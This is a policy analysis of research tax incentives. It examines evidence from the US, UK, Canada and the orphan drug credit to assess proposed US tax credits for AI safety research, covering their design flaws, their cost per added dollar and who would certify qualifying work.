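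The dollar total is less certain. The $18 billion figure is a fall of $63.5 million per company multiplied by 283 research-intensive companies. This assumes the same percentage effect at large and small companies, so it overstates the total if the smaller ones cut more sharply. The figure was $12.2 billion in a July 2024 draft. *R&D Investment Is Slipping* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigned for the old deduction, points to slower growth in business research after 2022, but ITIF concedes that this is a correlation.

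Companies with enough money mostly kept up their research and found the cash elsewhere. Across the whole sample, the December companies cut share buybacks by about a third and capital spending by nearly a fifth relative to the others, and companies that were not short of money made similar cuts. The companies that cut research were mostly small, young or losing cash. Among those ranked most financially constrained on an index of size and age, research fell by 26 percent, or only about $5 million per company.

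### After Congress restored the deduction

In a law signed on July 4, 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs for tax years beginning after 2024, according to NSF's *Section 174 updates*. Companies could also deduct their leftover costs from 2022 to 2024 over one or two years instead of following the original schedule, according to Morgan Lewis, and small businesses could amend their old returns. Cohn (2026) reported in *R&D tax break window closes July 6* that the window for recovering those earlier deductions closed on July 6, 2026.

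There is little evidence yet on how research responded. PYMNTS's *New Tax Deduction Encourages R&D Hiring in US* reports that the staffing agency Burtch Works put the rise in demand for developers at 15 to 20 percent, and that the job site ZipRecruiter saw more advertisements for research jobs. Both firms profit from hiring, and demand for AI engineers was also changing for other reasons.

The payments for 2022 to 2024 are close to a pure windfall, because companies had already done that research. The money could add to research only if a company had been short of cash. The new deduction lowers the price of future research, but companies may doubt that it will last. Andrew Leahey argues in *Fixing the R&D Tax Code Blunder Isn't a Victory, It's a Reset* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that companies now have reason to treat research incentives as temporary, even those in permanent law. A lab deciding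 whether to build up an alignment team over several years would have the same doubt about a safety subsidy.

### Small and large companies

Other studies of tax incentives, which use different methods and cover different countries, also tend to find positive effects. Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, used confidential tax returns to study the first decade of the US research credit. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020), in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, studied a 2004 rule change that let more small Canadian companies claim a generous credit payable in cash. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined company records from about 20 of them in *The Effects of R&D Tax Incentives and Their Role in the Innovation Policy Mix* (2020).

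| Tax incentive | Companies studied | Estimated response |
|---|---|---|
| British relief, 2008 | Medium-sized, assets near €86 million | Elasticity of about 4, and probably at least 1.4 |
| US deduction, 2022 | Public companies | Research 4.5 percent lower on average, 11.6 percent lower in the most research-intensive third |
| US research credit, 1981–1991 | US corporations | Elasticity of about 2 in the short run |
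| Canadian credit, 2004 | Small private companies | Research 17 percent higher |
| Incentives in OECD countries | Companies of all sizes | About $1.40 of research per dollar of tax support, with larger effects at smaller companies |

If the whole fall of 4.5 percent in the United States was a response to the 4.5 percent rise in price, the elasticity would be about 1 for the average public company and about 2.6 for the research-intensive third. But companies were also responding to the sudden loss of cash, so both figures probably overstate the effect of price. The British and Canadian schemes also combined the two effects, since both paid cash to companies without taxable profits. Agrawal and colleagues found a larger response from the Canadian companies that took the credit as a refund.

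The evidence on equipment shows the same pattern. Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions of the 2025 Reconciliation Act* notes that immediate write-offs for machinery raise investment most at small and cash-poor companies. In Rao's study, however, small and young companies seemed to reverse some of their early increases later.

The Congressional Research Service reports that older studies found an elasticity of about 1 and recent ones between 2 and 4, and from these it estimates that the US credit raises research by 8.6 to 34.3 percent. The upper end is hard to believe for large companies, which do most of the research. The British researchers warn against applying their estimates to companies of every size. They had no estimate for large companies, so they assumed an elasticity of 1.4, the lowest figure consistent with their data on smaller ones,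 and calculated that £660 million a year of relief for large companies had produced £1,258 million of research. If the true elasticity for large companies were 0.7, the relief would have produced roughly half as much research, which is less than the relief cost.

### Subsidies that end up in researchers' pay

All these studies measure research by spending, which rises when a company pays its researchers more, even if it hires no one. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this explains a good part of the apparent effect. Salaries make up most research spending and training a physicist takes years, so when the government pays for more research, employers compete for the same people and pay rises. Goolsbee compared US survey data on scientists' and engineers' pay with federal research spending and found that pay rose with spending,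 especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy might be 30 to 50 percent too high.

Suppose a credit cuts every lab's cost of employing researchers by 7 percent, and the labs' demand for researchers has an elasticity of 1. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracts only 0.25 percent more researchers, pay rises by 5.6 percent and the number of researchers by 1.4 percent. Spending on researchers rises by about 7 percent, so a study based on spending would find an elasticity of 1, although four fifths of the increase is higher pay. If a 1 percent rise in pay instead attracts 2 percent more researchers, pay rises by 2.3 percent and the number of researchers by 4.7 percent.

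The supply of top AI researchers looks closer to the first case. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Later that summer the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Tax policy did not cause these offers, but they show that competition for a few hundred well-known people mostly moves them between labs at higher pay. The research credit rewards such offers just as it rewards new hiring. If the whole $250 million counted as research wages, Meta would gain a net credit of about $17.5 million, before the reduced-credit election, for employing one person who was already an AI researcher.

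The supply of researchers is more flexible below the top level. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can retrain within a year or two, and labs recruit from all over the world. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that higher pay cannot account for most of the British response, because inventors move between countries and patents rose so much. The first reason applies less well to the frontier labs as a group, because they already employ many of the world's best researchers, whereas a small country can attract researchers from elsewhere.

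Higher pay should absorb less of a subsidy for safety work alone than of a general research subsidy, because labs could move capability researchers into safety teams without needing many more researchers overall. But the subsidy would still push up pay for experienced safety researchers, and Goolsbee pointed out that higher pay also raises costs for employers who receive no subsidy. Universities, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators hire from the same small group, so a tax break for the labs could leave fewer people to check the labs' work.

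Goolsbee's argument also needs adjusting because pay is a smaller share of costs at a frontier lab than in ordinary research. Cowx and colleagues cite research that found wages make up half or more of ordinary research spending, whereas Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent much more on research and training compute than on staff in 2025. If labs can get more chips only by outbidding one another, a subsidy for computing would raise prices and go partly to chipmakers and cloud providers. AI agents that can do some of a researcher's work make skilled labour less scarce, but they also need chips.

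### Applying the estimates to frontier labs

A tax incentive can increase research by lowering its cost or by giving money to a company that could not otherwise pay for a good project. The second effect seems to explain much of the response in Britain, Canada and the United States, but it hardly applies to a lab with as much cash as Anthropic. The American companies most like Anthropic financially were the ones that kept their research going when their tax bills jumped. That evidence covers only one year, when many companies still expected the tax change to be repealed, so the long-run response of rich companies could be larger.

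Labs are growing so fast that any response to price looks small. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If its research budget grew at that rate, it would rise by 7 percent in about 18 days. With an elasticity of 1, a general credit that cut the price of all its research by 7 percent would therefore let it reach each level of spending about 18 days sooner, or about two months sooner with the British elasticity of 4. The actual US credit would have a smaller effect, because it excludes most of the lab's computing.

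From 2022 to 2024 the deduction rule made American research more expensive, but the labs' spending still rose steeply. The rule could even create a tax bill for a company that was losing money. A lab with $4 billion of revenue, $3 billion of ordinary costs and $5 billion of domestic research in its first year would lose $4 billion. But it could deduct only $500 million of the research that year, so it would have a taxable profit of $500 million and owe $105 million. Perhaps the labs would have grown faster without the rule. But investors were willing to cover costs many times larger than the tax, which suggests that tax had little effect on the size of the labs' research budgets.

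Repeating the British or American method on frontier AI labs could not settle how they respond to tax changes, because there are only a handful of them and each changes strategy every few months. The British study drew on 5,744 companies and the American one on 1,011. The estimates are more useful for small companies that sell security tools or test models for dangerous behaviour. Such a company may well be short of cash, so a refundable credit could let it hire people it could not otherwise afford. A nonprofit evaluator generally pays no income tax, so it would need a refundable credit or a grant.

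The studies also measure total research, while the aim in AI is to change its mix. Cowx and colleagues could not see which projects companies dropped in 2022, so their results do not show whether long-term work suffered more than work on the next product. Rao found that companies responded to the credit largely by increasing the kinds of research that qualified for it. A credit restricted to safety work might therefore move a lab's reported spending towards safety even if it barely changed the total. How much the work itself changed would depend on how strictly the law defined safety research, because a lab could relabel existing projects. The tax returns Rao used cannot distinguish those from new ones.

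## The proposed US tax credit for AI safety research

The US research credit treats safety and capability research alike. In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a tax credit for safety research alone, which it hoped to get into that year's budget bill. Law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama separately proposed their own safety credit that year, as part of a larger scheme that would also reward buyers of safe AI systems and take money back from unsafe developers.

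### ARI's 25 percent credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research in eight areas: governance, security, robustness, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a publicly available safety policy covering areas such as risk assessment, incident response and human oversight. Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

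The safety policy requirement would add almost nothing to what the leading labs already do, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a policy already, as Haykel notes in ARI's explainer, *AI Security Tax Incentives*. The publication rule requires more and could spread safety methods to other labs. But a lab could choose which projects to claim for, and might claim only for work it was going to publish anyway.

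Haykel illustrates the credit with a hypothetical developer that has $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, 25 percent of which is $10 million. But he describes the $10 million as a tax-exempt portion of the developer's income. At a 21 percent tax rate, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, whereas a $10 million credit would save the full $10 million.

The example also applies the 25 percent rate to all of the developer's qualifying research. On that reading, last year's spending is a threshold, and a company that exceeds it earns credit on every qualifying dollar. Yet Haykel says the threshold exists so that the credit pays for new research rather than subsidising existing work. That would be true only if the credit covered just the increase. ARI's two documents are consistent with either reading, which would create very different incentives.

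For labs with no taxable profit, Haykel suggests that Congress could make the credit refundable or let them transfer it to another company.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's three mechanisms

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine a safety research credit with a credit for people who buy secure AI products, and would fund public AI safety work by recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft, the research credit would cover alignment research, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers), testing against deliberate attacks, and staff training in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modelled it on the orphan drug credit, which subsidises research on rare diseases. They accept that nobody can yet measure safety precisely, but they would start with broad, verifiable categories of spending and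 refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

Arbel (2026) develops the buyers' credit in a later essay, *Catalytic Regulation*, imagining a 10 percent credit on every token, the small unit of text by which labs usually charge. Only systems that passed a safety certification would qualify. The certifier would look at resistance to attack, safeguards against misuse, and signs of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Arbel compares the credit with tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign products for American buyers.

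A credit for buyers of certified models could influence labs much more than a research credit. A lab without a certificate would have to cut its prices by about a tenth to compete with a certified rival, which would cost it far more than a few extra safety experiments. If half of Anthropic's $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 had come from buyers who could claim the credit, the government would have paid about $850 million for that quarter and that company alone. If every leading model earned a certificate, none would have an advantage. The government would then be paying a tenth of eligible buyers' AI bills, and the extra demand would help to pay for more capability research.

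Recapture is limited because the government can take back only what it gave. A lab that had received $250 million in credits and then caused a serious accident would owe $250 million, less than a day and a half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A lab might not report a near miss if doing so could make it lose the credits. The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties, with the proceeds going to public safety research, according to the abstract on TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). Penalties could hurt a rich lab, but they would work much like fines and would probably meet the same opposition as regulation.

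### No bill in Congress

Axios reported in March 2025 that ARI was about to lobby Republicans to put its credit in the budget package. The timing looked favourable because Republicans had "virtually no appetite" for new AI rules and a tax break was easier to accept. The resulting law, enacted in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for all domestic research but contained no credit for safety.

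Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan remains an academic proposal. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. None of them appears to have included a tax credit for safety research, and that still seems to be true in early December 2026.

### The flaw in a previous-year base

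Suppose a lab's safety spending would double from $500 million to $1 billion even without a credit. The lab would then receive $125 million for doing what it had planned if ARI's credit applies only to the increase, or $250 million if it applies to all safety spending.

Doubling is a modest assumption, since Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A lab growing this fast could collect the credit while spending a smaller share of its research budget on safety. If that budget rose from $5 billion to $20 billion while safety's share fell from 10 percent to 5 percent, safety spending would still double and the lab would still get its $125 million credit.

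A credit on the increase also encourages very little extra work. If the growing lab spends one more dollar on safety this year, it earns another 25 cents. But the dollar also raises next year's base, so next year's credit falls by 25 cents. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the lab gains only 2.3 cents.

A lab does no better by making the increase permanent. If it spends an extra dollar every year, it gets 25 cents in the first year and nothing afterwards, which again works out at about 2.3 cents per dollar in present value. The 25 percent credit therefore lowers the price of safety work by a little over 2 percent. In *Tax Policy* (2009), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, estimated that the ordinary research credit lowered the price of additional research by 6.4 to 7.3 percent in 2005.

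A lab could also earn the credit by shifting safety spending between years. If it spent a steady $600 million a year, it would get nothing. If it alternated between $400 million and $800 million, it would get $100 million every second year for the same total spending. Large training experiments and payments to contractors are easy enough to shift by a few months. The ten-year limit would also distort spending, because an extra dollar in the last year would earn the full 25 cents without reducing later credits.

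Haykel's reading, in which the lab earns credit on all its safety spending once it beats last year's total, gives a much stronger incentive. An extra dollar earns 25 cents and doesn't reduce later credits, as long as the lab's safety spending keeps growing. But a lab that spent $1 billion last year would get $250 million if it spent one dollar more this year, and nothing if it spent $999 million. A lab unsure of next year's budget would have a reason to limit its safety spending in a good year. A lab just short of last year's total would be tempted to label another project as safety research.

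### The moving base of the 1980s

Congress made a similar mistake with the research credit it introduced in 1981. The credit paid 25 percent of qualified spending above a base, according to GAO's 1996 review *Tax Policy and Administration*. The base was the greater of average spending over the previous three years and half of the current year's spending. Congress lowered the rate to 20 percent in 1986.

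A company growing at a moderate pace earned 25 cents on an extra dollar of research in the first year and lost 8.3 cents in each of the next three. At a 10 percent discount rate, the gain was about 4.3 cents, nearly twice what ARI's credit would give on the narrow reading. Some companies could lose by doing more research. A company that more than doubled its spending earned only 12.5 cents, because half of each extra dollar went into the base. If its growth then slowed, it still lost 8.3 cents in each of the next three years and ended up about 8 cents worse off.

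The economist Rosanne Altshuler calculated in 1988 that the average company's marginal incentive in 1981 was only 1.3 percent, compared with the credit's advertised 25 percent (cited in Hall 1993, *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*). The figure is low partly because some companies had no taxable profit and could not use the credit immediately.

Economists disagreed about whether the credit was worth its cost. In 1989 GAO estimated that it had added $1 billion to $2.5 billion of research from 1981 to 1985 and cost $7 billion in lost tax revenue, or $2.80 to $7 for each dollar of added research. GAO thought the long-term benefits of the research might still justify the cost. Hall found that companies responded more strongly, with an elasticity of about 1, and concluded that the credit added more research than it cost.

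GAO recommended replacing the moving average with a fixed base that rose with the size of the economy, and Congress dropped the moving average the same year. A company's research no longer raised its own future base, so an extra dollar kept its full value. (The simplified credit later brought back a moving average in a weaker form.)

A base that grew with the economy would not work for frontier labs, whose spending would outgrow it within months. Congress could instead set the base as a share of each lab's total research spending. Suppose the credit paid 25 percent of safety spending above 5 percent of all research spending. A lab whose research budget grew to $20 billion while its safety spending grew to $1 billion would get nothing. Above the 5 percent threshold, an extra dollar of safety work would earn about 24 cents, and an extra dollar of capability research would reduce the credit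 by a little over a cent. The main drawback is that a lab could dispute its total research spending as well as its safety spending, and could lower the total by classifying some capability research as ordinary operating costs.

### A credit on all safety spending

The simplest alternative is a flat 25 percent credit on all safety spending. It would pay for a lot of research that labs already do, but it would lower the cost of additional safety work by the full 25 percent. Whether the credit is a good bargain depends on the elasticity. The table shows the effect on a lab that would spend $1 billion on safety without the credit.

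| Elasticity | Added safety work | Cost of the credit | Cost per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $25 million | $256 million | $10.25 |
| 0.25 | $63 million | $266 million | $4.25 |
| 0.5 | $125 million | $281 million | $2.25 |
| 1 | $250 million | $313 million | $1.25 |
| 2 | $500 million | $375 million | $0.75 |
| 4 | $1 billion | $500 million | $0.50 |

The flat credit costs the government less for each added dollar of safety spending than a credit on the increase. With an elasticity of 1, ARI's credit on the narrow reading would lead a lab that doubled its safety spending every year to add only about 2.3 percent more safety work. The government would pay about $5.60 for each added dollar, compared with $1.25 under the flat credit. The narrow credit costs less in total, which may be why incremental credits appeal to budget officials.

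A grant that paid a university to do safety research it could not otherwise afford would cost about a dollar for each dollar of research it added. The flat credit would add more research per dollar only if the elasticity is above about 1.3. Rich companies probably respond less than that, judging by the British and American evidence.

Arbel's argument, however, is about how labs divide their research budgets. He points out that drug companies were not short of money, yet the orphan drug credit changed where they spent their next dollar. If safety takes 6 percent of a lab's research budget, moving one percentage point of the budget from capability work to safety would raise safety spending by about 17 percent. An elasticity of 0.7 would be enough to produce that increase.

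Arbel expects the credit to affect research directors when they decide where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. But a tax credit goes to the company as a whole, and a research director would notice it only if the finance department passed it on to the safety teams. A lab could easily decide that a few hundred million dollars was not worth delaying its next model by a month.

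### Incentives and mandatory rules

Arbel published *Catalytic Regulation* in April 2026, when the White House was trying to remove barriers to AI development and the industry was fighting even mild rules. A tax credit avoids that fight because senators don't have to argue for restricting American companies. Arbel also thinks researchers know too little about AI safety to write good detailed rules, and that subsidised research would supply the missing knowledge. Courts might eventually treat the best labs' methods as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. He concludes that incentives have "positive expected value, with little downside". He doesn't think they are enough on their own, and has also argued for giving the government the power to pause AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*.

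Arbel's main example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors copy. The federal government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. The example supports his claim that a company can develop a safety method before any law requires it, but it also suggests that the method may not reach everybody without a law. Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet.

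By the autumn of 2026 many more people were asking for a law. On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessment of the most capable models. A week later Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate, calling for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. Their letter went much further than the voluntary credit ARI had proposed 18 months earlier, but did not withdraw that proposal.

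Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were already working on an AI safety bill after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). One idea was a legal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

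OpenAI's support makes a law more likely, but Stanciuc (2026) remarks in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* proposes a federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. ARI and its allies want states to keep the right to set stricter rules. Both sides want mandatory rules but could still spend months fighting over the rest.

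Arbel's political argument is therefore weaker than it was in April. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In a recent poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails on AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That distrust would make a tax break for those companies awkward to defend. A credit does have one procedural advantage, because the Senate can pass tax measures in a budget bill with a simple majority, while a testing law would normally need 60 votes. But ARI's credit did not pass in 2025, when that route was open and Republicans wanted incentives rather than rules.

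Legal requirements may suit work that labs already know how to do, such as running a known test for biological weapons knowledge before every release. A tax credit may suit research where Congress can't order a result, such as finding out how to stop a model from deceiving its users. If both existed, the credit should exclude anything the law already required, since the lab would have to do that work anyway.

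Whether incentives have little downside, as claimed, depends on their design. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spends $1.4 billion a year on computing for safety work, and a flat 25 percent credit on that amount would cost the government $350 million. If that spending grew as fast as the company's total compute, the credit would cost $1.4 billion the following year. That money could instead pay for independent research.

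A subsidy might also make the race between labs more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a developer that cared much more about safety than its rivals often reduced the risk of disaster, but subsidising one that cared only somewhat more could often increase it. The model concerns changes in the price of computing power, which developers can use for either purpose (*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*). A credit for safety work alone should be less dangerous. But if a badly designed credit gave a lab $125 million with no restrictions, the lab could spend it on anything, which would matter more for a smaller developer than for one as rich as Anthropic.

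Arbel says the most serious objection is that labs might pass off capability work as safety work. He replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. This seems too optimistic. Relabelling needs no elaborate scheme, and moving $10 million of salaries into the safety column would earn a lab $2.5 million under a flat credit. Actually changing its research plans would take the lab much more effort, so a credit too small to encourage relabelling would probably be too small to change the research.

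### Who could certify the work

ARI would let the IRS decide which projects qualified, and the IRS could consult other agencies. The professors' 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would also rely on the IRS's experience with research credit claims, and would require companies to document their safety work in detail.

The IRS has had difficulty administering the existing research credit. GAO found in 1989 that the IRS had questioned the credit at 79 percent of the corporations it audited, and that many IRS agents thought the definition of qualifying research was unclear. Twenty years later GAO still described the disputes as "extensive and acute". For a safety credit, agents would have to judge the purpose of a project as well as whether it was research. Narotzki notes that the tax authorities may lack the expertise and might have to retrain staff or bring in outside experts.

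The eight areas in ARI's proposal would make it harder to decide which research qualifies. "Human-AI collaboration" could include almost any work on making a chatbot pleasant to use. Haykel defines fairness as ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits, so a lab could argue that it includes improving a model's performance in Portuguese. Limiting the credit to alignment, security and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities would make such claims harder to justify, but it would lose the support of people who care most about bias or privacy.

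The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, has staff with more relevant expertise. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models under voluntary agreements with labs. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could ask the center to approve projects in advance, much as the Interior Department certifies restorations of historic buildings before their owners receive a tax credit.

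But testing a finished model is different from judging hundreds of research projects, and the center would need many more people to do both. It also depends on the labs' goodwill for access to their models, so it might hesitate to reject a lab's $50 million claim.

Independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to see what the research involves. They could look at which experiments ran on a cluster, talk to the staff and notice when a "safety" team was mostly improving a product. But they work there on terms the lab has agreed to. If they also controlled part of its tax bill, every disagreement would put money at stake, and the lab might become less open with them about what they were there to find.

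California may soon have more qualified outside auditors. LaCasse reports that the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models by the start of 2028 and set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The two laws behind these plans do not deal with tax, but a federal credit could accept auditors from the same lists.

The three bodies could also divide the work, with NIST writing the definitions, evaluators inspecting a random sample of each lab's claimed projects, and the IRS checking the costs. If a tenth of the sampled spending turned out not to be safety work, the lab would lose a tenth of its whole claim. The government could choose and pay the evaluators so that they did not depend on the lab for their fees. One percent of a $250 million credit would provide $2.5 million a year, enough for a small team.

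## The orphan drug credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel modelled their safety credit on a tax break for rare-disease drugs, the nearest precedent for subsidising research that companies neglect. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) explains that a drug company spends roughly as much developing a drug for 20,000 patients as for two million, so drugs for rare diseases seldom repaid the cost. Companies brought only ten rare-disease drugs to the US market in the decade before 1983. Congress also found that some companies had shelved promising drugs because they couldn't patent them or couldn't expect to recover the cost of trials.

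The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials and seven years of market exclusivity, during which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not approve the same drug from a rival for the same disease. Developers of orphan drugs also avoid the FDA's application fees and can apply for grants. The Reagan administration did not budget for the grants in 1983 or 1984, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of the policy.

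### How a drug qualifies

Congress first defined a rare disease as one so uncommon that a company could not reasonably expect US sales to cover a drug's cost. Companies found this difficult and expensive to prove, and few responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, under which a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Government inspectors later called the number "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

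A company sends the FDA epidemiological evidence of how many people have the disease. If the FDA designates the drug as an orphan drug, the company can claim the credit on human trials between designation and approval. Most foreign trials do not count, and neither do costs that a grant covers.

At the 35 percent corporate tax rate that applied until 2018, the credit halved the after-tax cost of a trial for a profitable company. A company that spent $100 on a trial received a $50 credit and saved another $17.50 by deducting the rest, so the trial cost it $32.50 instead of $65. The ordinary research credit cuts the cost of research by only about 7 percent.

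### Clinical trials before and after the Act

The best evidence comes from Wesley Yin's *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006), which counts new clinical trials for 1,177 uncommon diseases from 1981 to 1994. It compares 1,023 diseases that stayed below the 200,000-patient limit with 148 that stayed above it. The list of diseases came from a patient organisation and has hardly changed since the Act passed, so companies could not have added diseases to it to qualify.

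From 1981 to 1983, companies started an average of 11 trials a year for the rare diseases in Yin's study, and from 1984 to 1994 they started 72 a year. But trials for the more common diseases also rose, from 19 a year to 70. After allowing for that growth, Yin estimated that the Orphan Drug Act raised the number of new trials for rare diseases by 68 percent.

Three years is a short period for establishing the earlier trend, and trials for rare diseases were already rising quickly. Yin therefore also looked at six diseases, including AIDS, whose patient numbers passed the limit at different times. New trials for them fell by about 30 percent afterwards, which supports the main result, though the sample is small.

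The effect was strongest in the first three years, when trials nearly tripled relative to more common diseases. After that it was less than half as large. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients it mostly faded, probably because companies had run out of shelved drugs to test. It lasted for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, but there were only nine of those, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Yin (2008) concludes in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* that a tax credit does less where potential revenue is small, because it lowers costs without raising sales. Only 226 of the 1,023 rare diseases had any new trial in the 11 years after the change.

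### Narrow subgroups of common diseases

A company can also qualify by developing a drug for a subgroup of patients with a common disease. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for a drug for its late stages, which fewer than 200,000 Americans have. Yin uses the case to show how a company might test a drug on a subgroup, collect the credit and then sell the drug to everybody with the disease. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company may not advertise them. The tactic is therefore most attractive for diseases only slightly above the 200,000-patient limit, because a company with a very large market would lose too many sales without advertising.

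Some subgroups are medically real, so Yin looked for signs of artificial ones. When the six diseases became too common to qualify, trials for subgroups that still qualified nearly quadrupled, while trials for the whole diseases fell. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases several times as often as other orphan drugs with the same number of officially eligible patients. The subgroup drugs were about a third less likely to contain a new molecule.

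*R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009) estimates that such subgroups account for half of the total response to the Act, but that companies would have done only 10 percent of that work anyway. Relabelling would then account for about 5 percent of the response. The 2006 working paper was more critical, classing a quarter of the added trials as artificial subdivision and at least a tenth as relabelling. It suggested making companies repay some of the subsidy once sales outside the approved use passed a set level.

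Genetic tests have since made subgroups easier to define. Bagley and colleagues report that 16 percent of orphan approvals from 2009 to 2015 were for subsets of diseases identified by biological markers. Drugs for rare diseases rose from 5 percent of new drugs in the late 1980s to 43 percent in 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

### The credit and market exclusivity

Yin attributed the increase in trials to the tax credit. Companies could patent most orphan drugs, and a patent protects more than the Act's exclusivity does, so exclusivity may have added little. But Bagley and colleagues cite a study which found that exclusivity outlasted every patent on half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, almost exactly the period Yin studied. The credit and exclusivity also began together and applied to the same drugs, so comparing rare and more common diseases cannot separate their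 effects.

Exclusivity now seems less important, since it outlasted the patents on only 18 percent of orphan drugs approved from 2005 to 2014. RAPS, a society for regulatory staff, reports that exclusivity provided 17 percent of the total time orphan drugs were protected from competition. Companies may still value it as insurance against losing a patent case. The drug executive John Crowley told BioCentury (2024) that exclusivity was the Act's most powerful incentive for his company, Amicus, because it "sets a floor for protecting innovation".

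Europe has offered ten years of exclusivity since 2000 but leaves tax credits to individual countries, and orphan drug approvals have risen there too. This suggests that protecting revenue can work without a large credit. But the European evidence doesn't fully separate the two effects either, because many companies develop a drug for both Europe and the US and can claim the US credit.

A tax credit and a period of exclusivity help different drugs. Suppose trials cost $100 million. With a 50 percent credit, a company should go ahead if it expects to earn more than $50 million from the drug. If it instead got exclusivity that raised earnings by half, it should go ahead only if the drug would earn more than about $67 million without exclusivity. Neither would make trials worthwhile for a drug that could earn only $10 million.

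The rarest diseases have fallen behind. In *R&D and market size*, Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2020) studied FDA designations from 1983 to 2016. The predicted gap in yearly designations per disease between the most common group of rare diseases and the rarest was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than from 1983 to 1992. Their model suggests that the incentives, particularly those that increase revenue, may have contributed.

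### The cut to 25 percent

In 2017 the House voted to abolish the credit. After lobbying by drug companies and patients' groups, Congress instead halved it to 25 percent, starting in 2018. Legislators expected the change to save about $32.5 billion over ten years, according to Center Forward's *Orphan Drugs* (2018). In the example above, the drug would have to earn $75 million rather than $50 million, so the effective cost of trials rose by 50 percent. With an elasticity of 1, companies would have cut spending on trials by about a third.

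Drug developers and policy scholars expected much less than that, according to BioCentury's *Not so bad*, because companies could still charge high prices and kept the Act's other benefits. Crowley said the cut "has to have had an impact". Yang's master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (2022), compared the number of drug candidates for rare and common cancers before and after the cut. The number for rare cancers fell relative to the number for common cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small and the period short, so the result does not rule out a substantial effect.

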